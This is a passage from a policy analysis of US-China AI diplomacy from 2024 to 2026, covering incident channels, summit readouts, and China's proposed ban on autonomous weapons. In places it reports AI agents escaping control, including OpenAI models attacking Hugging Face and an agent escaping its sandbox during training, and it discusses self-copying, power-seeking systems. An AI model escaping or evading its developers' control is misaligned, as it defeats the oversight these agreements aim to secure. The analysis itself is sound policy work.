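Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked Castillo and Chan what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China to work with it on frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power. Amodei might answer that the controls give China a reason to negotiate. But because of those controls, China also has reason to suspect that any agreement would preserve its disadvantage.

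An equal limit without export controls would remove most of this objection, but might not remove all of it, depending on the kind of limit. In the earlier example, a Chinese laboratory 6 points behind needs six months to reach today's American level if it improves by 12 points a year. If everyone slows to 8 points a year, it needs nine months. An identical speed limit would thus keep the American lead at 6 points but lengthen it from six months to nine, and a Chinese negotiator might reasonably call that containment too.

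Amodei's waiting period could work differently. It applies to models that advance the frontier of capabilities. If the frontier means the best capabilities in the world, a Chinese model that only matched an American one would not have to wait. A treaty with this rule would slow whichever country was ahead and let the other catch up. China would therefore have little reason to call it containment, though the United States could refuse it on many grounds.

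Some of the experts in Qi's article made a broader accusation, that Americans who want to slow down and those who oppose any moratorium both aim to contain China. By that reasoning, any American position on the pace of AI would count as containment. Their real objection is to American attempts to stay ahead, and a limit that applied equally to both countries would satisfy them only if they believed that the United States had stopped trying to do so.

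### Who should set the pace

Gong's complaint about powerful figures with vested interests would not apply to a limit that governments had negotiated, so it is an argument for having governments decide. The complaint was only partly fair to Amodei, who asked governments in September to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators and proposed legislation in November. He wants the state to enforce the rules, although a company that drafts the rules can influence them a great deal.

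The commerce ministry had made a related complaint in its September statement on distillation. In the Chinese text, the spokesperson accused Washington of tying individual companies' interests to national security, and some American AI companies of putting broad geographical restrictions in their user agreements. This complaint also objects to private interests backed by state power, and it would be much weaker if the two governments agreed on the same rules for both countries' companies.

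Gong's own proposal might still count against such an agreement. He wants evidence and market forces to set the pace, but the two may conflict. Evidence that models were escaping their developers' control would be a reason to slow down, but customers might still demand stronger models. Letting the market set the pace would also return the decision to the people Gong distrusts, because Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies competing in it. If he gave priority to evidence, he could accept a negotiated limit that took effect when tests showed a specified danger.

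His most practical request was for mandatory incident reporting. According to Kanchwala, he wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents companies must report, so that the notification mechanism the two governments announced after their September summit could start working. A shared record of accidents would also provide some of the evidence on which he wants the pace of AI development to be based.

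## What China has agreed with the United States

The notification mechanism that Gong wants to see working is one of the few things the American and Chinese governments have agreed on about AI. Since May 2024, their leaders or officials have discussed AI in Geneva, Lima, Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen. They did not limit what either country may build at any of these meetings, but some of what they agreed on could make it easier to reach a limit.

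### From talk to a limit

Governments usually approach a limit through weaker agreements, which form a rough scale:

1. In a dialogue, officials exchange views. Neither side promises anything except to turn up.
2. Under incident notification, each side warns the other when one of its AI systems has done something dangerous.
3. With a shared principle, both sides endorse the same statement about how people should build or use AI, without settling what would breach it.
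4. A specific commitment defines what each side will or will not do, closely enough for both to recognise a breach. A promise not to start any training run above 10^27 operations would be one.
5. A verified limit adds some way for each side to check that the other is keeping its promise.

The scale runs from least restraint to most, but agreements that involve more restraint are not always harder to reach. Two presidents can endorse a principle in a sentence, whereas incident notification requires a government to tell its main rival promptly that a laboratory has lost control of something, and the rival learns from the admission. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials recommend AI safety talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably see this too,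 which gives them a reason to disclose as little as possible.

### Geneva, Lima and a suspended channel, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, a foreign ministry official, led the Chinese side, and officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side. The talks produced no agreement or joint statement. The Americans reported that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese reported that they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI. No second round took place while Biden was president.

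Two months later, on 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry announced that it was putting off further talks with the United States on a different subject, nuclear arms control, because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States had not broken any rule of those talks. China did much the same in an emergency in February 2023, when its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

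An AI incident channel could fail in the same way, most easily during a crisis over Taiwan, when a false alarm would be most dangerous. Such breaks can be temporary. By November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin were announcing agreements that covered nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). But a limit on AI that depended on constant communication would need protection against breaks, such as a promise to keep the channel open during other disputes.

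Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to both governments, affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. This is a shared principle, but it comes closer to a specific commitment than the other agreements because it names a single decision. A country that let a computer launch nuclear missiles without a human order would clearly breach it.

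Other cases are less clear. Suppose an AI system predicts that missiles will land in ten minutes and recommends a counterstrike, and a president approves it. A person has made the decision, but with almost no time to question the system's advice. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to see how much its leaders would depend on such advice. The statement also required little of either side, since neither had wanted to hand the decision to a machine, and it did not affect the training of any model.

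### Beijing, May 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two governments agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the presidents discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing. On the scale above, the outcome falls slightly short of a dialogue, because the two sides had only agreed to have one. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were also unsure how much the newly announced channels would deliver.

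On 24 July, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the presidents' consensus on AI, according to Xinhua. Asia Times (2026) reports that some commentators in the Chinese press were more suspicious, and thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May described the two countries as building a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September the basis was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", a change that matters for any later bargain. In a briefing to reporters covered in Xinhua's *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that respect includes respect for each side's territorial integrity and core interests. For China, that means Taiwan above all. If Beijing suspended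 the AI talks over Taiwan, it could now say that Washington had broken the terms of the relationship first.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The dialogue finally began in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations and six days after the foreign ministry had condemned "fear-mongering" over AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for eight hours, according to Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

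Diplomats conducted the Geneva talks. Moving AI to the trade negotiators has advantages, because both governments value that channel and its members can make deals across several subjects. But either side may be tempted to use AI safety as a bargaining chip in negotiations over tariffs and coal.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a second *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the last night of the visit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. China published eight points of consensus, and Caixin put the incident channel in the headline of *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The Chinese column below draws on Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Wang Yi's briefing.

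| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"; both sides agreed to use the term | A dialogue on "artificial intelligence"; nothing about a new term |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incident channel | Both sides agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Both sides agreed to establish one for "AI-related incidents" |
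| Misuse of AI | Not in the AI passage | Both presidents agreed to prevent it jointly |
| Human control | Not in the AI passage | Xi told Trump that both countries had a duty to ensure it |

The two governments describe the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words, so these are the firmest results of the year. Only the Americans say the two sides agreed on vocabulary, and Chinese officials have kept saying "artificial intelligence". The American term, "super intelligence", can mislead because Trump uses it for AI in general, not for the superhuman systems that safety researchers mean. He thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Super Intelligence Dialogue therefore covers AI in general, including chatbots, and neither government has agreed to do anything specific about superhuman systems.

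Only China says that the two countries jointly undertook to prevent misuse of AI. The difference may be one of emphasis, since few governments would object to preventing misuse. Because misuse means people doing harm with AI, an agreement to prevent it would not cover a model that escaped its developers' control.

### What counts as an incident

The incident channel would belong to the second step of the scale if it were working. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, but that the fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

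Whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the July break-in at Hugging Face depends on the definition of an incident. OpenAI's models had attacked a private American company, so Washington could have decided that the attack threatened nobody's national security and reported nothing. If an incident were any escape from a test environment, Washington would have had to report it, and China would have had to report similar escapes by its own companies' models. Both governments would learn much more about how often control fails under this broader definition, but it would be harder to accept because it covers events that companies would rather keep quiet.

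Wang Zhiyuan thinks the main unsettled question is who decides that a threat is serious. He says China wants parity and fears that the United States will set the threshold alone. He also says Bessent leads for the Americans, while no Chinese official has clearly taken charge of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

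He traces the channel to a near miss that he says CNN reported on 18 September. In that account, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The talks in New York opened two days after CNN's story.

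The dates suggest that the two events may be linked, but neither government has connected them, and Reuters had reported plans for the dialogue on 21 July, according to Asia Times. The story is more useful for judging whether a hotline for AI incidents would work. A hotline would probably not have helped in this case, because the Americans did not know until the last moment that an incident was under way.

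### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides' next meeting to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Common tests would make a later commitment on capabilities easier to write. The same report says Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

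The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The fullest American account is an interview Bessent gave the next day, which Reuters reported and AsiaOne republished as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds Trump's remarks on regulation. Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the official Chinese account in English, and the CAC's website has a longer version in Chinese.

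| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | Both presidents agreed that a human must be involved | Not mentioned |
| Human control of AI in general | Not mentioned | Xi said the two countries should coordinate to ensure it |
| AI security risks | Not mentioned | Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against them |
| Cooperation on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned | Trump called for more of it, along with farm products and energy |
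| Global rules for AI | Trump opposed them | Not mentioned |
| Chips | Bessent defended the restrictions | Not mentioned |
| Next step | Not mentioned | Both sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" |

The two accounts of this meeting have much less in common than those of September, and no line on AI appears in both. The Chinese text presents Xi's demand for human control as his own proposal and does not record Trump's agreement. Bessent presents human involvement in military decisions as a joint achievement, but China has not confirmed it.

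He may well be right about what Xi said. China had already accepted the principle for nuclear weapons in 2024, and its diplomats regularly ask for human control over weapons at the UN. Official readouts also leave things out. But only one side has published the Shenzhen understanding, which makes it a poor basis for a complaint if the other side later ignores it. For now, it is weaker than the Lima statement.

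Bessent also described the understanding in three ways, with different meanings. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An officer who ordered a drone attack and let the drones choose their targets would satisfy the last version but breach the first. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

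Bessent's word "involved" sets a weak requirement. If Wang Zhiyuan's account of the cargo ship is correct, an analyst asked the question, officers read the answer and soldiers prepared to act on it, so people were involved at every stage. Somebody prevented the boarding by checking the evidence, which Bessent's wording would not have required.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese text includes the phrase, and the report names no specific guardrail. Trump's rejection of global rules does not contradict the report, since two countries can agree on guardrails between themselves. Still, the report is weak evidence of an agreement that both governments would have had good reason to announce.

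The Chinese text includes two details that the English version omits. Xi said that communication between the two sides' teams had to keep up with that between the presidents, which may mean the teams were lagging. When Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", he added that the two countries should deal fairly with each other's concerns, which for China include chips.

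### The missing November round

It is uncertain whether the second round of the dialogue took place in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a "Shenzhen dialogue" for sharing testing methods and creating the alert channel. But neither Bessent's interview after the meeting nor the Chinese readout mentions a separate session, names anyone who led one or reports an agreed test.

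The presidents' own conversation may have served as the second round, since He Lifeng, who had led the Chinese side in New York, attended it. If it did, the round's only published result was the disputed principle on military decisions. The incident channel also seems not to have been working yet by 2 December, because Gong was still asking the two governments that day to agree on what to report through it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

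### Xie Feng's guardrails and brakes

Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, made the most direct Chinese offer of joint restraint in an interview that *Newsweek* published on 30 September. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) quotes him saying that the two countries "need to jointly install guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race".

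Xie spoke of acting "jointly" with another country, which Ding Xuexiang's remark about brakes did not mention, but Xie did not propose when either country should slow AI development. The only concrete measures he mentioned were the dialogue, the incident channel and joint prevention of misuse, all of which the governments had already announced.

Xie had also expressed some concern about haste. In a speech to American business leaders on 17 June, he said that AI must develop in an orderly way, according to a Sina report. In the report's headline, he rejects "savage growth" (野蛮生长) and the staking out of territory on horseback (跑马圈地). The image of riders seizing land suggests that he was at least as worried about companies or countries shutting others out as he was about haste, though supporters of a slowdown could still quote the speech.

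Most of Xie's comments on AI in the interview argue for openness. He asked Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around the technology and called decoupling and self-isolation "the real recipe for risk". As an example, he cited Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July break-in. This one case does not support his broader claim that openness creates no insecurity. Open models are also hard to slow or stop, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

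Edemilson Paraná is more hopeful about joint measures in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. Paraná thinks that communicating about incidents and agreeing on where human control is indispensable could make the race less likely to become self-reinforcing. These measures could reduce misunderstandings, but they would not remove the main reason for racing, because a government that learns promptly of its rival's accidents may still fear that rival's progress.

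### China's conditions

Chinese officials attach three main conditions to cooperation on AI: equal standing, no technology blockade, and a role for the United Nations. A hypothetical agreement between the two countries might set a common cap on the size of training runs, with inspections on both sides.

The UN would be the easiest of the three to accommodate, because China has not insisted in these talks on a cap administered by a UN agency. Wang Yi did not mention the UN when he described what the presidents had agreed on AI, and China joined a two-country dialogue without it. Guo Jiakun presented that dialogue on 28 September as a way to promote AI for good around the world, according to another Sina report. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports, so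 Washington would reject a UN-administered cap.

A bilateral cap could also meet the substance of China's complaint that small clubs write rules for everyone else, because it would bind only China and the United States. They could register the treaty with the UN, as the UN Charter requires of all treaties, and let other countries join later. That might be enough for Beijing, and it would not give the UN any power that Washington would have to oppose.

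A treaty could partly establish equal standing by giving both countries the same cap, the same inspection rights and an equal say in any change. For the incident channel, they could agree on a list of reportable events, so that neither would decide alone what was serious. But "fairness" as Wang Yi explained it goes further, because he said it means that neither side pursues a one-sided, absolute advantage. Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, an aim that equal treaty rights could not remove.

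The technology condition is the most difficult. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved. According to Wang Zhiyuan, Greer had already excluded the controls from the September talks.

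China held the New York dialogue 12 days after American agencies accused its companies of distillation, and Xi asked for coordination on AI risks three days after the new chip rules. So although its officials complain about blockades, China has not made lifting them a condition for dialogue, incident notification or a shared principle.

A cap on training would be different, because the controls would affect how much China could do under it. If both countries had the same cap and the present controls stayed in place, American laboratories could reach the cap many times a year, while Chinese ones might reach it once. A bilateral limit could meet China's condition only if the United States relaxed the controls as part of the deal, or if the two sides also limited each country's total computing power for training.

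## Autonomous weapons: support for a ban, and a narrow definition of what is banned

China and the United States have spent more than a decade in talks about autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, but they have not started negotiating a cap on AI training. China has gone further on these weapons than on frontier AI by calling for a legally binding ban and listing the features of the weapons it would cover. Few weapons, if any, would have every feature on the list.

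### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The CCW is a framework with five protocols, each containing rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol, and they have not adopted one since 2003. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which is open to every interested state, UN agencies and registered campaigners (Wareham, 2018, *Report on Activities*). From 2024 the group worked on recommendations for a review conference in November 2026 (Lieber Institute, 2026, *Human Responsibility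 Retained*).

### What China has asked for

In December 2016, China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) and urged states to agree on a definition of these weapons. Its model was the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not their development.

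On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation told the expert group that it wanted to negotiate and conclude a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, asked what this covered, the delegation replied that China would ban their use, but not their development or production. Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, added China to its list of 26 countries in favour of a ban, with an asterisk.

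China had also submitted a new position paper a few days earlier. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that this paper did not repeat the support for a protocol, and that China argued in it against any prejudged outcome that might impede the development of AI. It also contained China's definition, under which a lethal autonomous weapon has five features:

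- **Lethality.** It carries enough payload to kill.
- **Autonomy.** No person intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
- **Impossibility of termination.** Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its environment and expands its abilities in a way that exceeds human expectations.

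In December 2021 China submitted a broader paper on military AI. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called the paper China's first proposal to regulate the field, according to Xinhua (2021). The following August, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It defined unacceptable weapons by nearly the same five features and suggested that states work towards a legal instrument prohibiting weapons with all five.

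China said an acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous but would always be under human control. People would have to be able to suspend it at any time, and it would have to comply with the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, keep civilian harm proportionate and take precautions. Each country would choose its own measures for regulating these weapons.

This is one of the few places where the Chinese government has explained what it means by human control, a phrase its leaders leave undefined when discussing AI in general. The standard is fairly low, since a weapon can be under human control even if no person chooses its targets, as long as someone can suspend it and it operates lawfully.

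### Three weapons and five features

The ban would apply only to weapons that have all five features. China wrote in 2022 that the features of an unacceptable weapon were "not limited to" these five, but requiring a sixth feature as well would narrow the ban further.

Three examples show how the test works. The first is a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. In this example, an operator watches its video feed and can recall it until the final dive. The second is a swarm of 50 drones that looks for military vehicles and attacks them without further orders. It has no abort command, and its software does not change in flight. The third is a sentry gun on a border that fires at anything warm that moves. The guards have left, but a switch in the guardhouse turns it off.

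| Feature | Recallable munition | Drone swarm | Sentry gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy throughout | No | Yes | Yes, while nobody watches it |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes | No |
| Indiscriminate | No | No | Yes |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No | No | No |
| Banned by the five-feature test? | No | No | No |
| "Acceptable" by the 2022 standard? | Yes, if the operator obeys the laws of war | No, because nobody can suspend it | No, because it cannot tell soldiers from civilians |

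China's proposed ban covers none of the three weapons. The sentry gun would kill a lost child as readily as a soldier, but it falls outside the ban because it has a switch, even though nobody is in the room to use it, and because it does not learn. Two of the three weapons also do not qualify as "acceptable". China proposed to prohibit unacceptable systems and regulate acceptable ones, so it has no rule for weapons in neither category, which may include some of the most worrying ones.

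The swarm is the most important case, because armies want weapons like it. It falls outside the Chinese ban partly because it selects its targets. A machine that looks for military vehicles is not killing "regardless of targets", even if it sometimes mistakes a school bus for a truck. If the swarm could also learn in unexpected ways, it would have four of the five features and still be legal. Better targeting software therefore makes a weapon less likely to be banned under the Chinese definition, but campaigners object to weapons selecting their own targets. The campaign's definition, in Wareham's report, covers any system that identifies, selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control, so it would include both the swarm and the sentry gun.

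The evolution feature is hard to apply. Designers who build a weapon that learns presumably expect it to learn, so a government could say that whatever it learned was within expectations. If the weapon did exceed them, people would find out only after its use. China seems to have recognised the difficulty, since in 2022 it encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

One of the five features is indiscriminate effect. The laws of war already forbid attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, so any use of a weapon with all five features would almost certainly be illegal today. Few commanders would want one anyway, because a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills regardless of target may kill the soldiers who launched it.

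If negotiators required lethality and autonomy plus at least one of the other three features, the ban would cover seven of the 32 possible combinations instead of one. It would ban the swarm, because nobody can stop it, and the unattended sentry gun, because it is indiscriminate, but it would still permit the recallable munition. China's five features could therefore be the basis of a serious treaty if a weapon did not need all five to be banned.

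### Votes and summits since 2023

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and China abstained. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, went further and called on the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. According to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 163 countries voted for the resolution, nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. China did not vote against it, but Løvold does not list the abstentions, so his account leaves unclear whether China supported it.

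China's preference for the CCW helps explain its abstention in 2023. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the convention's annual meeting, calls the CCW the "most appropriate forum" for discussing these weapons and stresses consensus. A majority can pass a resolution against China's wishes in the General Assembly but not in the CCW. The paper also calls for a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns. It does not call for a ban or mention the two categories of 2022.

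Governments have also discussed military AI at summits outside the UN that produce declarations with no legal force. China endorsed the general "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. It did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

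The simplest explanation for why China joined in The Hague but not in Seoul may be that it is comfortable with general principles and becomes more careful as texts become more detailed. China often objects to small groups writing rules outside the UN and might have done so here, but that would not explain why it joined in The Hague. It also did not reject everything in the Seoul text, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a principle that Xi affirmed with Biden two months later.

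### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November had two treaty proposals to consider. Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. Russia, the United States and Israel were among the countries opposing any timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting.

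Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday they were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and neither was in the text by 3:30 a.m.

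The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives 2028 as the target date. The instrument may not be legally binding, and every party can still veto its contents.

China's part in this is much less clear than Russia's. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), also relaying the *Guardian*, lists China with Iran and the European and NATO states as expressing "support or willingness" for a new protocol. That category is broad, and willingness to have a protocol evidently did not commit a government to much. The same report includes France and Germany among the countries that resisted new law and preferred a nonbinding agreement, even though both had joined a call for a strict negotiating mandate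 in October.

Russia's opposition also makes China's support hard to interpret. A government that dislikes a treaty can safely support it in public if it is confident that another country will block it. China may not have been doing this, and nothing in the accounts of the conference suggests that it worked against the proposal. But China gave up nothing by supporting the proposal, because it never had to decide whether to accept a negotiating mandate that was about to pass.

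### A way to claim virtue, or an opening offer

Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, noticed that China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day in 2018 that China's diplomats called for a ban. The timing was embarrassing, but the two announcements were consistent, because the proposed ban did not cover development and a swarm that selected its own targets would not have met its definition of a banned weapon.

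Kania's strongest evidence is the Chinese military's own dictionary, which in 2011 defined an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A weapon that distinguishes its targets is not indiscriminate, so one that meets this definition could hardly ever meet the diplomats' definition of a banned weapon. She suggests that China might want to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue, while preserving its own flexibility. This would be consistent with "legal warfare", the Chinese military's term for using law to constrain an opponent.

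In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) contrast China's repeated support for a ban with its other positions. They find "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relationship between people and weapons.

The more generous interpretation is that China made an opening offer. Governments rarely begin a negotiation by proposing to ban weapons they are building, and others have used definitions that suited them just as well. For years, Britain described an autonomous system as one that could understand higher-level intent, which no weapon could do. The ban on blinding lasers was also narrow and did not prohibit development, so China was asking for the kind of treaty the CCW had produced before.

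China's main rivals have also resisted a treaty much more openly. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel explicitly rejected new law at the 2018 meeting, and the United States and Russia voted against starting negotiations in 2026. If China's only aim were to avoid constraints, it could have joined them with few consequences.

However, the Chinese and American positions are closer than their votes suggest. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war. China proposes the same for "acceptable" weapons. They disagree about a treaty to ban weapons that neither country is likely to want.

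China's definition hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, whereas an opening offer might be expected to change over time. This counts only slightly against the generous interpretation, because the expert group was not negotiating a treaty and nobody was offering China anything in return for a broader definition. The sceptics are right about what the definition would do, but their case about why China chose it is weaker. The talks on the new instrument should provide better evidence. If China agrees to ban weapons with fewer than five of the features, that will show its position was negotiable.

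### Four questions for a pledge on frontier AI

The Chinese position on weapons sounded like a major concession until people asked what it covered. The same questions are useful for any pledge to restrain AI:

1. Does it forbid developing the system, or only using it?
2. How does it define what it forbids?
3. Who verifies that everyone complies?
4. Would any current programme have to stop or change?

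If China proposed a treaty banning "uncontrollable" AI, it would follow naturally from Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control, and many governments would welcome it.

A ban on use alone would make very little sense for uncontrollable AI. It makes some sense for weapons, because a missile in a warehouse does not hurt anyone. But the OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox in September 2026 was still in training. A company would be most likely to lose control of a system while building or testing it, before a ban on use applied. The scientists who signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence therefore asked for a ban on development.

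If the drafters adopted the standard from China's 2022 paper, AI would count as controllable as long as people could suspend it at any time. A company might claim that even the September agent met this standard, because OpenAI ended the training run, though only after the agent had escaped.

Defining banned AI by a list of features that a system must have all at once would be as risky as it is for weapons. TC260's 2024 scenario of lost control combined self-copying and power seeking with self-awareness. That combination is reasonable in a warning, but a ban that required all three would leave a system legal even after it took over thousands of computers, as long as nobody could prove that it was self-aware. A better rule would cover any system with at least one of the dangerous abilities, or require developers to show in advance that they could keep control.

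China's 2022 paper lets each country decide how to implement the paper's measures for acceptable weapons. If an AI treaty did the same, the Chinese and American governments would each judge whether their own country's models were controllable, and each would have a strong reason to pass them. The IDAIS scientists proposed independent checks to prevent this.

One simple test of a ban is to ask a government which of its own projects would have to stop. China has not named any weapon that its proposed ban on autonomous weapons would affect. For AI, the obvious candidate is the "fully self-training" model that Zhipu hopes to build. A ban on systems that can improve themselves without human help might stop that project, but a ban on systems that have already escaped human control would not affect it until the model escaped.

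A pledge can be worth having even if it stops nothing today. Weapons are easier to ban before armies depend on them, and the same may be true of AI systems that do not exist yet. But a pledge on AI should at least cover something that companies are likely to build next. China's five-feature definition of a banned weapon fails the equivalent test, because armies are instead moving towards weapons that select targets well and that their own side can switch off.

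### Where the comparison fails

A treaty can require an army to give its drones an abort command, because the army chooses whether to include one. But a company could build an uncontrollable AI by mistake, after training a model it expected to control. A treaty on frontier AI therefore has to settle how much risk a developer may take and what evidence it needs before going ahead, which is harder than any question in the weapons talks.

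China would also give up more by accepting a limit on frontier AI. A ban on a class of weapon that it did not want would not affect its factories or hospitals, but a limit on training might slow the AI Plus programme. China's support for a narrow weapons ban is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a limit on training. Its caution about restricting weapons is also weak evidence that it would refuse one, because the military has its own rivalries, and secrets to protect.

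Limits on the largest AI models should be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons. Whether a drone needs a person's approval before it attacks depends on its software, which an army can quickly change after inspectors leave. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to hide. Inspectors who found a large data centre would still have to learn what its owners were training.

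The weapons talks also involve 128 countries, each with a veto, while China and the United States could do a great deal about frontier AI by themselves. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute was already calling in July for pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare. If only China and the United States were negotiating, Russia could not block the result, so China could not count on it to stop a text that China had supported in public but did not want.

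## Do the statements signal willingness to accept reciprocal limits?

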